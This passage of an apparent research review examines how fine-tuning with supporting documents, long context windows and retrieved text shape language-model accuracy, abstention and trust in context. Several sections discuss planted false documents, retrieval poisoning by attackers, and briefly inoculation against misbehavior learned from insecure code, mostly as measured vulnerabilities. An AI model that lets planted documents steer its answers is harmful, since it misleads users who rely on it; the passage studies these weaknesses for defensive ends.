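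The trait also returns under other prompts, as we would expect if the model had stored it but failed to recall it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly well beyond programming. Inoculation made such behavior rare, but the prompt "You write secure code" could still trigger it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, inoculated traits appeared even under a direct negation, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". The models had learned these traits and tied them to certain kinds of prompt.

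How strongly a trait stays tied to the prompt depends on which training examples carry the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared adding the inoculation instruction to every example with adding it to only some and giving the rest a single neutral prompt. With the neutral prompt, the unwanted trait leaked more in an experiment on poetic style and less in one on harmful financial advice. In the financial advice experiment, the model also kept less of the intended trait.

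Inoculation is good evidence that informative context during training can limit what a model does when that context is absent. It's weaker evidence about stored facts, because GPT-4.1 could already speak Spanish before this training.

### Why the main experiment cannot decide

Uzunoglu and colleagues measured accuracy without documents, which both explanations predict will fall. Their baselines suggest that the right explanation may depend on model size. At 0.6B, training on bare questions raised accuracy by about 9 points, while training with eight relevant documents left it almost unchanged. This fits a storage failure, in which the context-trained model missed a gain. At 14B, training on bare questions raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, so a missed gain explains little of the context-trained model's 5.7-point deficit. Most of the deficit must come from knowledge or skills that the model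 had before fine-tuning and that were then overwritten or no longer used.

These are net changes, however. The 0.6B model could have gained on some questions and lost on others, or learned something from the documents and failed to recall it. The test questions never appeared in training, so what the 0.6B model gained from bare questions was probably more a general skill, such as handling ten options, than a set of facts. Because fine-tuning on a single narrow subject can itself lower accuracy, part of the 14B model's drop may be unrelated to context.

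The models fine-tuned only in attention did slightly worse without context than those fine-tuned only in the feed-forward layers. This weakly suggests a recall failure, but the differences are too small to rely on.

Two further tests on the same models could show whether the knowledge was never stored or was stored but not retrieved. One would put eight irrelevant sentences before each test question, which restores the training format without providing any help. If accuracy rose, the knowledge must already have been stored. The other would briefly train the context-trained law model on bare economics questions and then test it on bare law questions, with an untuned model given the same economics training as a control. A quick recovery in law, beyond any gain in the control, would suggest that the knowledge was stored but not retrieved. Removing the LoRA update BA would not distinguish the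 two explanations, because it restores the original model whatever the update did.

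## Irrelevant, insufficient and misleading context

A model can detect that context is absent, but it may be unable to detect that context is misleading, because a false document can look exactly like a true one. Irrelevant and insufficient context are between these two in difficulty. To detect irrelevant context, a model has to compare the document's subject with the question's. To detect insufficient context, it has to work out what information would answer the question and check whether the documents contain it. To detect misleading context, it needs information from outside the document, such as a fact stored in its weights, a second document or a reason to distrust the source.

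Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the difference in three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five retrieved passages. In one condition, the search system had ranked all five highly but none contained the answer, which this report calls insufficient context. In the other, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong one of the same kind and combined that passage with four that lacked the answer. The prompt told the models to abstain, or decline to answer, if the context did not contain enough information.

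With insufficient context, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. With misleading context, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. Asking them to first consider whether the context was sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

Setiawan counts each of these answers as a failure, which is a little harsh. The prompt told the models to answer only from the context, and the edited passage contained enough information to answer. The models also had little knowledge to check the passage against, since they got only 12% of these questions right without documents. They did better on questions that combine facts from two passages, where a swapped name often breaks the link between the passages. They may have noticed only that the passages no longer fit together, not that anything was false.

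### Documents that do not settle the question

When documents are irrelevant, a model should answer as if they weren't there. Models can usually do this, but irrelevant sentences in a math problem can still cause errors. In earlier work that Setiawan summarizes, replacing the right context with irrelevant material sometimes made models better at abstaining.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a question's context sufficient if some answer is plausible given the information in it, and insufficient otherwise. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a program can do it while a system is running. But a false document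 can also be sufficient, because the plausible answer doesn't have to be correct.

Joren and colleagues labeled 115 difficult examples by hand and recorded how five models from 2024 responded. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
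| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Only 52 examples had insufficient context, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 40.4% corresponds to 21 wrong answers. Still, every model abstained more often when the context was insufficient, but also gave a substantial number of wrong answers.

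To study larger datasets, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether each example's context was sufficient, after it had agreed with human labels 93% of the time. On Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, GPT-4o correctly answered 61.4% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers. In other cases, the documents supplied one fact and the model's weights another. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised accuracy by 2–10% on the questions the system answered.

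Adding documents also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contain the answer. The wrong answers models give when the context is insufficient are better evidence that documents make them answer when they should abstain.

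Newer models still have trouble abstaining when they are unsure. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models may recognize in their reasoning that information is missing and still give a definite answer. Conflicting evidence can make this worse. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a benchmark with five levels of evidence, on which models answered too often when the evidence conflicted.

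Earlier turns of a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier answer from the assistant made a Gemma model abstain 31.9 points less often when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on a claim made gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, abstain 41.3 points more often. That increase may only mean that the model could not confirm what the user had asked it to confirm.

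### True documents about something else

A document can mislead without containing anything false. Suppose a user asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, and the search returns a document that correctly gives the figure for January 1, 2016. A model that ignores the difference in dates will answer with the wrong figure.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, built 959 multiple-choice questions around such near misses. For each question, they wrote a false document that assigned the same wrong answer to the right date, place or person. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model had answered correctly without documents. The near misses led the models to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and the false documents did so 75.4% of the time.

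Both figures are probably too high for questions the models really knew, because a model can guess right among five options. On a smaller set of questions that models answered correctly under three orders of the options, the rates were 18.4% and 55.3%. OLMo-2-13B also followed near misses 72.8% of the time, and excluding it would lower the average from 29.3% to 20.6%.

Wang and colleagues separately asked models whether a near-miss document applied to the question, and the models correctly said no 62.4% of the time. When that document was the only one they were given, the models still chose its answer on 20.3% of the questions where they correctly said it did not apply.

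A second, correct document helped much more against near misses, where it cut the rate from 29.2% to 0.9%, than against false documents, where it cut the rate from 75.4% to 21.0%. This is probably because a true statement about 2016 doesn't contradict one about 2015, so the model only has to pick the document with the right date. With a false document, it has to choose between two conflicting statements about the same date. The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false document came first and 3.9% when it came second. The documents followed the question in these prompts, so the first document was also the closest to the question, and either its order or its closeness could explain the difference.

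### One sentence, four situations

Whether a model should follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training depends on why the two differ. In a hypothetical example, the model learned that Lind chairs a committee, but the document names Okafor.

| Situation | Why the document names Okafor | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Okafor replaced Lind after the model's training ended | Okafor |
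| Fiction | The document is a short story, and the user asks who chairs the committee in the story | Okafor |
| Honest error | The writer confused two committees | Lind |
| Planted document | A fraudster wants payment requests to go to Okafor | Lind |

A model that always follows its documents is right in the first two situations and wrong in the other two. A model that always answers from its weights gets the opposite results. In this report, "misleading context" refers only to the honest error and the planted document.

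The wording of a request can show whether the user wants an answer based on a fictional passage or on the real world. One test passage in *Task Matters*, a study discussed below, attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. "The dance party" is the right answer if the user asks what the passage says, but not if the user asks how the grooves formed.

The other three situations can produce the same input, so no training method can make a model reliably right in all three. The input must contain more information to distinguish them, such as a date, the name of the source or a second document. Sometimes the subject helps. For example, the outcome of a past event can't change, so a document that contradicts a well-known outcome is unlikely to be an update.

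Honest errors include documents that were once correct but are now outdated. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) studies cases where such documents override a model's correct answers. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of the paper's questions correctly, depending on the subject, so an outdated document could lower its accuracy much more than a good one could raise it.

Search systems don't reliably filter out errors, because they mostly rank documents by relevance. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how shark cartilage stops tumors. The question assumes that it does, and the best-matching documents may include pseudoscientific articles that make the same claim. About a quarter of contexts retrieved from the web also contain conflicting information, according to earlier work cited by Setiawan.

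### How reliable a document has to be

Let m be the probability that the model's own answer is right and t the probability that the document's answer is right. Take m = 0.64, roughly the accuracy of the 14B model in the main experiment without documents, and t = 0.9. If the errors are independent, then:

document right and model wrong: t(1 − m) = 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324
model right and document wrong: m(1 − t) = 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.064

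When exactly one of them is right, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favor of the document.

| Reliability of the document (t) | Odds, document to model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 56 to 1 | Document |
| 0.90 | 5 to 1 | Document |
| 0.64 | 1 to 1 | Neither |
| 0.30 | 1 to 4 | Model |

Following the document is better whenever t, the probability that the document is right, is greater than m, the probability that the model's own answer is right. This holds even if their errors are not independent. The probability that only the document is right is t minus the probability that both are right, and the probability that only the model is right is m minus that same amount, so the difference is always t − m. The odds that the document is right rather than the model do depend on whether the errors are independent.

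Both answers can also be wrong. If there are ten options and errors are spread over them at random, the document is right in about 77% of disagreements, the model in 15% and neither in 8%. The document is therefore wrong in nearly a quarter of the cases where it contradicts the model, even though it is right nine times out of ten overall. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the model should report the disagreement rather than choosing one answer without mentioning it.

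A single value of m also hides differences between questions. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on 60% of the questions and 17.5% of the time on the rest, for an average of 64%. If it always follows a document with t = 0.9, it scores 90%. If it gives its own answer on the first group and follows the document on the second, it scores 93%. At t = 0.5, the same two policies score 50% and 77%. The second policy only works if the model's confidence reliably indicates which group a question belongs to.

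Training only on supporting documents does not encourage such a policy, because t is in effect 1 during training, and following the document is then the best choice however confident the model is. Compared with training on questions alone, such training raised the 14B model's score in the main experiment by 3.2 points with supporting documents and lowered it by 14.9 with misleading ones. If every question comes with documents, the result is a net gain as long as fewer than about 18% of questions come with misleading ones.

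The t that matters is the one for the question being asked. In a collection where 999 of 1,000 documents are accurate, t is high on average but close to zero for the question that an attacker wrote the false document to match.

### How current models handle false documents

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 3,629 questions about news events from before and after the models' training data ended. Each question came with a passage that supported either the right answer or a wrong one. The prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give whichever answer it believed. The table shows how often the models gave the passage's answer when it was wrong and when it was right.

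| Model | Planted answer, older events | Planted answer, newer events | Right answer, older events | Right answer, newer events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% | not tested | 71.6% |

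Without a passage, the models answered only 1.3–10.0% of the questions about newer events correctly, so they had almost no knowledge to check a false passage against. The results for older events are more worrying because GPT-5.1 could answer 78% of those questions without a passage. It must have followed the false passage on at least a quarter of the questions it could answer, even if it also followed it on every question it couldn't.

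On older events, results got worse when a prompt told the models to verify that the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, and to use it as the main basis for the answer. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy with true passages fell to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. A fluent false passage can pass all three checks. On 902 newer questions, Lai and Huang also told five models to prefer the passage without checking it, and all five gave the planted answer more often. Telling models to prioritize the passage therefore seems to cause most of the harm.

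Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that GPT-5.2 often followed passages it should have ignored and also resisted some it should have followed. They first established what each model they tested believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages.

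The plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question has more than one defensible answer. The score of 33.7% therefore measures how well GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to ignore the passage rather than how easily false information misleads it. Conflict had little effect when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

The same confusion can affect models that grade answers. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the passage recommended polishing a decayed tooth with sandpaper. An answer based on the passage gave the expected "yes" and repeated the advice. GPT-4o graded it as wrong because the advice was dangerous. A developer who uses a model to score tests with false documents should check some grades by hand.

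More recent models have also followed false worked examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, wrote 3,500 prompts in which a user presents a false theory with several examples. In one, the user calculates force by multiplying mass by final velocity and dividing by time, then asks for the actual average force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 meters per second in 3 seconds. The right answer is 8 newtons, but the user's formula gives 24. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer to 50% of the prompts and the user's answer to 40%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true answer to 13% and the user's to 82%. Four other models gave the true answer to 33–40%.

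These scores partly depend on how the models interpreted the request. People who supply worked examples usually want the pattern continued, as in the fictional case above. The word "actual" suggests that the pattern should not be continued here, but a model that answers 24 may have misunderstood the request rather than the physics.

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested six models on two collections that contained documents written to produce wrong answers. Open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 frequently gave the planted answers on one of the two collections, while gpt-5-mini mostly abstained. Abstaining prevents the harm the attacker intended, but the user doesn't get an answer.

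### Following the context or resisting it

The main argument for having a model follow its documents is that they supply information the model lacks and an operator can update them without changing the model. A model that overrides its documents loses both advantages. In FutureBench, true passages raised accuracy on newer events from at most 10% to between 72% and 87%.

But this argument depends on the documents being reliable. When the passage was false, the same models gave the planted answer for 72–94% of the newer events. If anyone can add to the collection, strangers can control the answers of a model that always follows its documents.

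The argument for resisting misleading passages is that models often have the correct answer from training and can give it despite the passage. Lai and Huang tried a prompt in which they warned models of deliberately misleading passages and told them to put their own knowledge first. On questions about older events, all five models gave the planted answer less often, while accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. In 552 cases, GPT-5.1 had switched from a correct answer to the planted one under the checking prompt, and the warning prompt restored the correct answer in 546 of them.

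This is a good result, but the test did not isolate facts that a model learned correctly and that have since changed, which is where resistance does the most harm. The older questions concern past events, and a true passage about them mostly confirms what the model already knows. For the newer events, the models mostly had no answer of their own. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should assume that a passage contradicting its knowledge is probably wrong, which is bad advice when the passage reports a fact that has changed.

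Methods that help models resist misleading context can also make them perform worse with good context. Setiawan tested a rule that made a model abstain when its answer from the documents differed from a confident answer without them. The share of questions it answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3% with misleading documents, but also from 79.3% to 33.4% with good ones. In Wang and colleagues' near-miss tests, an instruction to use only applicable context halved the wrong answers from near misses, mostly through abstention, but accuracy with a correct document fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

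Following the context seems the better default when an operator controls the collection and keeps it current, because t is then probably higher than m. The case for resisting the context is strongest for settled facts and for collections that outsiders can edit. A model can switch between following and resisting only if its input or instructions show which situation it is in.

### Whether training with context causes the vulnerability

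Most of these measurements show that current models are vulnerable to false documents. They don't show whether training caused the vulnerability, because they were made on finished models without a comparison model that had different training. In the main experiment, misleading documents already hurt the untuned 14B model, and context training made this weakness worse.

Some evidence about abstention comes from Joren and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique questions with documents. Its correct answers rose from 28.8% to 31.4%, abstentions fell from 11.8% to zero, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6%. But every training example had an answer, even if the documents did not settle the question, so the model may have learned never to abstain. Fine-tuning on the same questions without documents might have had the same effect, but they did not test this. Changing 20% of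 the training answers to "I don't know" only brought abstention back to about 2%, and correct answers fell to 23%.

Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause. They tuned each of four models with two existing methods that teach models to learn from examples in the prompt. MetaICL trains on many tasks presented this way. Symbol Tuning also replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so that only the examples reveal the task. The table gives the percentage of true answers on the false-theory prompts.

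| Model | Before tuning | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6 | 20.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.1 | 21.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7 | 3.1 | 17.5 |

This kind of training can do serious damage, but doesn't always. Three of the eight tuned models lost 12 to 15 points, while the other five changed by less than two. All eight gave more answers that followed the false theory, but in those five, these mostly replaced answers that had matched neither the theory nor the facts.

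Results from Li and colleagues bear directly on the idea that uniformly reliable context teaches a model that t is 1. Before tuning, Qwen3-8B gave the true answer 23.1% of the time. After training on a mixture in which some examples showed a rule that did not apply to the question, it gave the true answer 28.9% of the time. After equally long training without those examples, it did so only 15.1% of the time. These prompts contain worked examples rather than retrieved documents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to retrieval.

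## Whether the length of the context matters or its relevance

The main fine-tuning experiment used only short documents and varied their relevance, not their length, so its result is not evidence that long contexts cause problems.

An experiment can vary three things independently: the length of the training inputs, how much of their content helps with the answer, and the length of the input at test time. Outside such experiments, the first two usually change together, because a longer excerpt from the same book or case file generally contains more relevant material.

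### Window length in pretraining

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once. Uzunoglu and colleagues pretrained models with 20 to 750 million parameters from scratch, using windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Every run used 10 billion tokens, in four passes over the same books. Each book had at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window held more of one book rather than several unrelated texts. They tested the models on short items without any added context.

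As the context window grew, accuracy rose until about 2,048 tokens and then declined, both on closed-book multiple-choice questions and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192 tokens. These turning points were statistically significant for all three kinds of test at all four model sizes. Performance declined even though training with longer windows took more computation. The 259-million-parameter model took 83 GPU-hours to train at 32,768 tokens and 28 at 512.

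This is good evidence that a long training window can lower accuracy on short questions, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence about the reason, because relevance and length rose together. The best window also depended on how long the test items were:

| Test set | Average item, in tokens | Best training window | Window divided by item length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 28 | 512 | 18 |
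| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 | 32 |
| LAMBADA | 88 | 2,048 | 23 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 | 15 |
| WikiSPAN | 504 | 8,192 | 16 |

This suggests a rival explanation, that models trained on long windows get little practice with short inputs. In a window filled from one book, only the first 100 predictions have fewer than 100 tokens before them. They make up about 20% of all predictions at a window of 512 tokens, 5% at 2,048 and 0.3% at 32,768. A model trained at the longest window could therefore do badly on a 65-token question even if its weights held just as much knowledge. The Penn Treebank result fits this explanation better than a loss of stored knowledge, because the best training window for Penn Treebank is the shortest of all, even though it mainly tests how well a model predicts short stretches of text, not facts.

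The amount of training data may matter too. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) cites theoretical work by Shi and colleagues in which the best context length depends partly on dataset size. Ten billion tokens is very little by current standards, so if more data makes longer contexts easier to learn from, the peak for a commercial model could be far beyond 2,048 tokens.

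Shorter context windows also did better in a larger experiment. In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, with windows of 512 to 16,384 tokens. Average scores on nine benchmarks generally fell as the window grew, and removing the models' positional encoding did not change this.

Short windows still did better when each window contained randomly chosen web documents joined end to end. Most of the text a longer window adds is then about something else, so its relevance can't explain the decline. Models did best when they could not attend from one document to another, which also leaves most tokens with a short context. Length itself therefore seems to hurt pretraining. But a model can avoid much of this harm and still end its training with a long window. When the window started at a few tokens and grew during training,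 benchmark scores were up to 3.7% higher than with a long window throughout.

The size of the window is also a poor guide to how much context a model trains on. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in training with 16K windows (K = 1,024 tokens), 72.6% of the loss came from tokens with less than 4K of their own document before them. If each window were filled from a single book, such tokens would make up about 25% of the total. Two models "trained at 16K" can therefore have trained on very different amounts of context. Giving more weight to tokens with a long context improved long-context scores and hardly changed results on ordinary questions, though the reweighting was small, raising those tokens' share of the loss from 27.4% to 30.3%.

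### Short and long versions of released models

Uzunoglu and colleagues also compared short-context and long-context versions of released models. They compared windows of 4K and 128K for Microsoft's Phi-3, at 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, and windows of 8K and 65K for OLMo 3, at 7 and 32 billion. The long-context version did worse in 23 of 24 comparisons on general benchmarks, and the difference was significant in 20 of those 23.

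This result covers much larger models than the pretraining study does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long-context model in each pair also had more training. OLMo 3's 8K models come from the end of the second stage of pretraining and its 65K models from the end of the third, while Phi-3's 128K models went through context extension and additional post-training. Further training on different data can lower some scores regardless of document length.

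Extending the window also changes how a model represents token positions, which can hurt performance even without further training. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) changed only the position encoding in Llama-3-8B, and its average over five short benchmarks fell from 66.0 to 64.0. Training on a mixture dominated by long documents lowered the average only slightly further, to 63.5. When the mixture was 60% long documents and 40% a better selection of short ones, the average was 65.5. The drop in a released model could therefore come largely from the changed position encoding and the choice of short data.

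The size of the gap also depended on the prompt. For Phi-3, the evidence that the long version was worse was stronger without worked examples than with them in all six pairs of comparisons. Context dependence could produce this pattern, because worked examples are a form of context. But worked examples also show models how to generate the letter of an option, as the test required, so the long versions may just have been worse at giving an answer in the expected form.

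Some of the loss is temporary. Gao and colleagues found that short-task scores fell when long-context training began, recovered as it continued, fell again when they raised the context length from 64K to 512K, and recovered again. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) reports a small loss in models that read both images and text, whose average on short tasks fell from 66.5 to 65.5 after training on long data alone.

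### Long examples in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, long examples can improve performance on short tasks. *When Long Helps Short* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on five datasets, using about a billion tokens in each run. Every run started from the same model, which Gao and colleagues had already extended to 512K, so the runs differed only in the fine-tuning. The two short datasets, UltraChat and Tulu v2, contain general instructions and conversations. The table gives average scores on nine short benchmarks in math, coding, general knowledge and common sense, and then the average without LAMBADA.

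| Dataset | Average example, in tokens | Passes over the data | Average score | Without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 568 | 8.5 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Tulu v2 | 1,759 | 1.7 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| LongAlpaca | 9,358 | 8.9 | 58.2 | 56.9 |
| LongMIT | 78,716 | 0.2 | 57.8 | 56.1 |
| ChatQA2 | 9,548 | 0.8 | 58.3 | 56.9 |

All three long datasets beat both short ones, but the margin over Tulu v2 is less than a point and comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of context use in which the model predicts the last word of a passage from the text before it. UltraChat does much worse than all the others, and a large part of its deficit is in coding, where its content is a more likely cause than its length. The results are good evidence that long fine-tuning examples needn't harm short tasks, but they don't establish that length helps.

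To compare how the models used memory and context, Zheng and colleagues gave them false statements and then asked about them. In one prompt, they wrote that Shijiazhuang is a new city in the USA and then asked whether Shijiazhuang is in China. The model trained on UltraChat gave the true answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 50% for the one trained on ChatQA2. The 50% score could reflect random guessing, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, or a model that accepted the false statement half the time.

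The shift was smaller for facts about technology, celebrities and sports. On average across these topics, true answers fell from 67% with UltraChat alone to 42% with ChatQA2 alone. Mixing the datasets reduced the shift, with 61% true answers when a tenth of the data was ChatQA2 and 51% when half was. The prompts present the false statement as new knowledge the model should have, so a model that accepts it may be treating it as an update.

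The experiments with swapped modules are harder to reconcile with the Information Abundance Paradox. Zheng and colleagues exchanged the attention layers of the UltraChat and ChatQA2 models, and then separately exchanged their feed-forward layers:

| Test | UltraChat model | With ChatQA2's layers | ChatQA2 model | With UltraChat's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention swapped, math problems | 54.7% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
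| Feed-forward swapped, capital cities | 90.0% | 92.4% | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| Feed-forward swapped, Natural Questions | 40.7% | 45.7% | 50.6% | 46.9% |

The better attention layers are consistent with the paradox, since training with long documents should improve the use of context, but the better feed-forward layers are not. If helpful documents reduce what the weights contribute, ChatQA2's feed-forward layers should have worsened factual recall, but they improved it in both models. The reason may be that ChatQA2 taught the model to give short factual answers, while UltraChat taught it to hold a conversation. The better recall also came with a stronger tendency to believe false statements, so the two losses in the main experiment don't have to occur together.

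The datasets differ in more than length, which makes all of these comparisons hard to interpret. ChatQA2 was built to improve long-context use and retrieval-augmented generation, so its examples train a model to answer from supplied text. UltraChat's examples are conversations, often with no document to consult. Relevance therefore changed together with length. Two long datasets can also have different effects on short tasks. In *LongForge* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.9 on nine short benchmarks after fine-tuning on one long-context dataset and 64.5 after fine-tuning on another, a difference almost as large as the one between UltraChat and ChatQA2.

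The main experiment produced the same kind of shift toward the context with only 200 tokens of documents, so helpful content is enough to cause it. Content is therefore the more likely cause of most of the shift in ChatQA2 too, although length may contribute. To check, one could cut every ChatQA2 document down to the passage that answers the question and fine-tune a second model on the shortened examples. If length matters, the second model should base fewer answers on false statements in its context.

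Fine-tuning on long examples may not be necessary to perform well on long inputs. Gao and colleagues got their best average on long tasks by fine-tuning their extended model on UltraChat alone. Replacing 1% of the data with synthetic long examples lowered this average from 55.7 to 54.1, and replacing half lowered it to 43.3. The model had already learned to handle long inputs in the earlier stage of training.

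### Long inputs at test time

A long input can lower a model's accuracy even when its training hasn't changed. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the information needed for a problem and the question. When they extended the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the original problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy at solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

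Longer context can lower accuracy even when the added text can't distract the model. When Du and colleagues masked 30,000 tokens of filler so that the model could not attend to them, its accuracy on MMLU still fell from 62.8% to 41.7%. Larger commercial models mostly lost less. With 30,000 spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on math problems, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on the math problems.

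This effect differs from context dependence, because the helpful information was in the input throughout. It also doesn't mean that models trust long documents more. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) gave two models passages that contradicted what the models remembered. The more irrelevant text the researchers added around a passage, the more often the models answered from memory. The passage probably became harder to find or use, so a false statement buried in a very long input may do less harm than the same statement in a short one.

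Fu and colleagues also tested STRING, a method that changes how a model encodes positions so that it can use distant text more easily. STRING improved answers when the context contained the information. When the context was irrelevant, STRING made models more likely to take a wrong answer from it, even though they had learned the right one. STRING doesn't change the weights, so they must still have contained the right answer. Better use of context can therefore interfere with recall without changing what a model has stored.

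Naturally long inputs can cause a sharper drop. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the F1 scores of open Qwen models fell from about 0.55 to 0.3 beyond a certain length, well before the inputs filled the 128K window. Longer documents may also come with harder questions, which would explain part of the drop. But more text can help when it contains the information needed to answer the question. The model by Gao and colleagues scored 31.7 on questions about books when it could read the first 32K tokens, and 49.7 when it could read up to 512K.

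### Models with million-token windows

Fine-tuning a model on questions with helpful documents would probably make it more dependent on context, whether its window is small or holds a million tokens or more, as some current models' windows do. This happened in several model families with short documents. The evidence also supports checking short-task scores after extending a model's window, because they often drop by a point or two. Good short training data and further training can recover much of the loss.

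The claim that a million-token window itself makes a model more dependent on context is an extrapolation. The experiments that varied the pretraining window stopped at 32K tokens and 1 billion parameters. The longest training inputs in the other studies were 512K tokens, and Gao and colleagues did not test how their model handled false documents. Applying the pattern in the table of test lengths to a million-token window would also be an extrapolation. The pattern is based on five averages from models with at most 750 million parameters, and the window would be about 30 times longer than any they used. In that table, the best windows were 15 to 32 times as long as the average test item. At the same ratio, a million-token window would suit items of roughly 31,000 to 67,000 tokens and be far too long for ordinary questions.

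Developers also usually pretrain with a short window and extend it later, because training at full length from the start is too expensive. Most of a long-context model's knowledge therefore comes from training on shorter inputs. When Uzunoglu and colleagues extended 259-million-parameter models trained at 512 tokens, accuracy again peaked and then declined. That makes the decline harder to dismiss, but each extension used 2.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the original training. In a commercial model, the extension could be a much smaller share of total training.

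Results from one model family may not carry over to another. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), models looked very similar before context extension, but seemingly minor differences in architecture changed their long-context scores by more than 10 points afterward.

One result for a million-token model is evidence against greater dependence on context. Fu and colleagues asked questions such as what a certain book's author liked most, which required the model to recall the author from its weights and find the author's favorite thing in a long text. In the version without additional distracting facts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a million-token window scored 97.7%, compared with 86.4% for the standard version. The million-token model had evidently not lost the ability to combine the two sources, but it only had to recall who wrote each book, and the text never contradicted this.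 A more direct test would compare checkpoints from just before and just after an extension to a million tokens on the same short questions, with supporting, misleading and absent context.

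## Training methods that keep a model accurate with and without context

The context-trained models that lost the most accuracy in the main experiment had trained only on documents that supported the right answer. Developers can instead vary the documents between examples, withdraw them as training goes on, teach the model to give the same answers without the documents as with them, or update only selected parts of the network. Each approach has helped in some tests. But most studies measured only one or two of the five conditions, and some methods raise accuracy in one condition while lowering it in another.

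### Mixing conditions in the training data

In the least-squares example, a predictor that was trained with and without context and could tell which case applied matched the better specialist in each. The equivalent for a language model is to include some training questions with no documents or with unhelpful ones.

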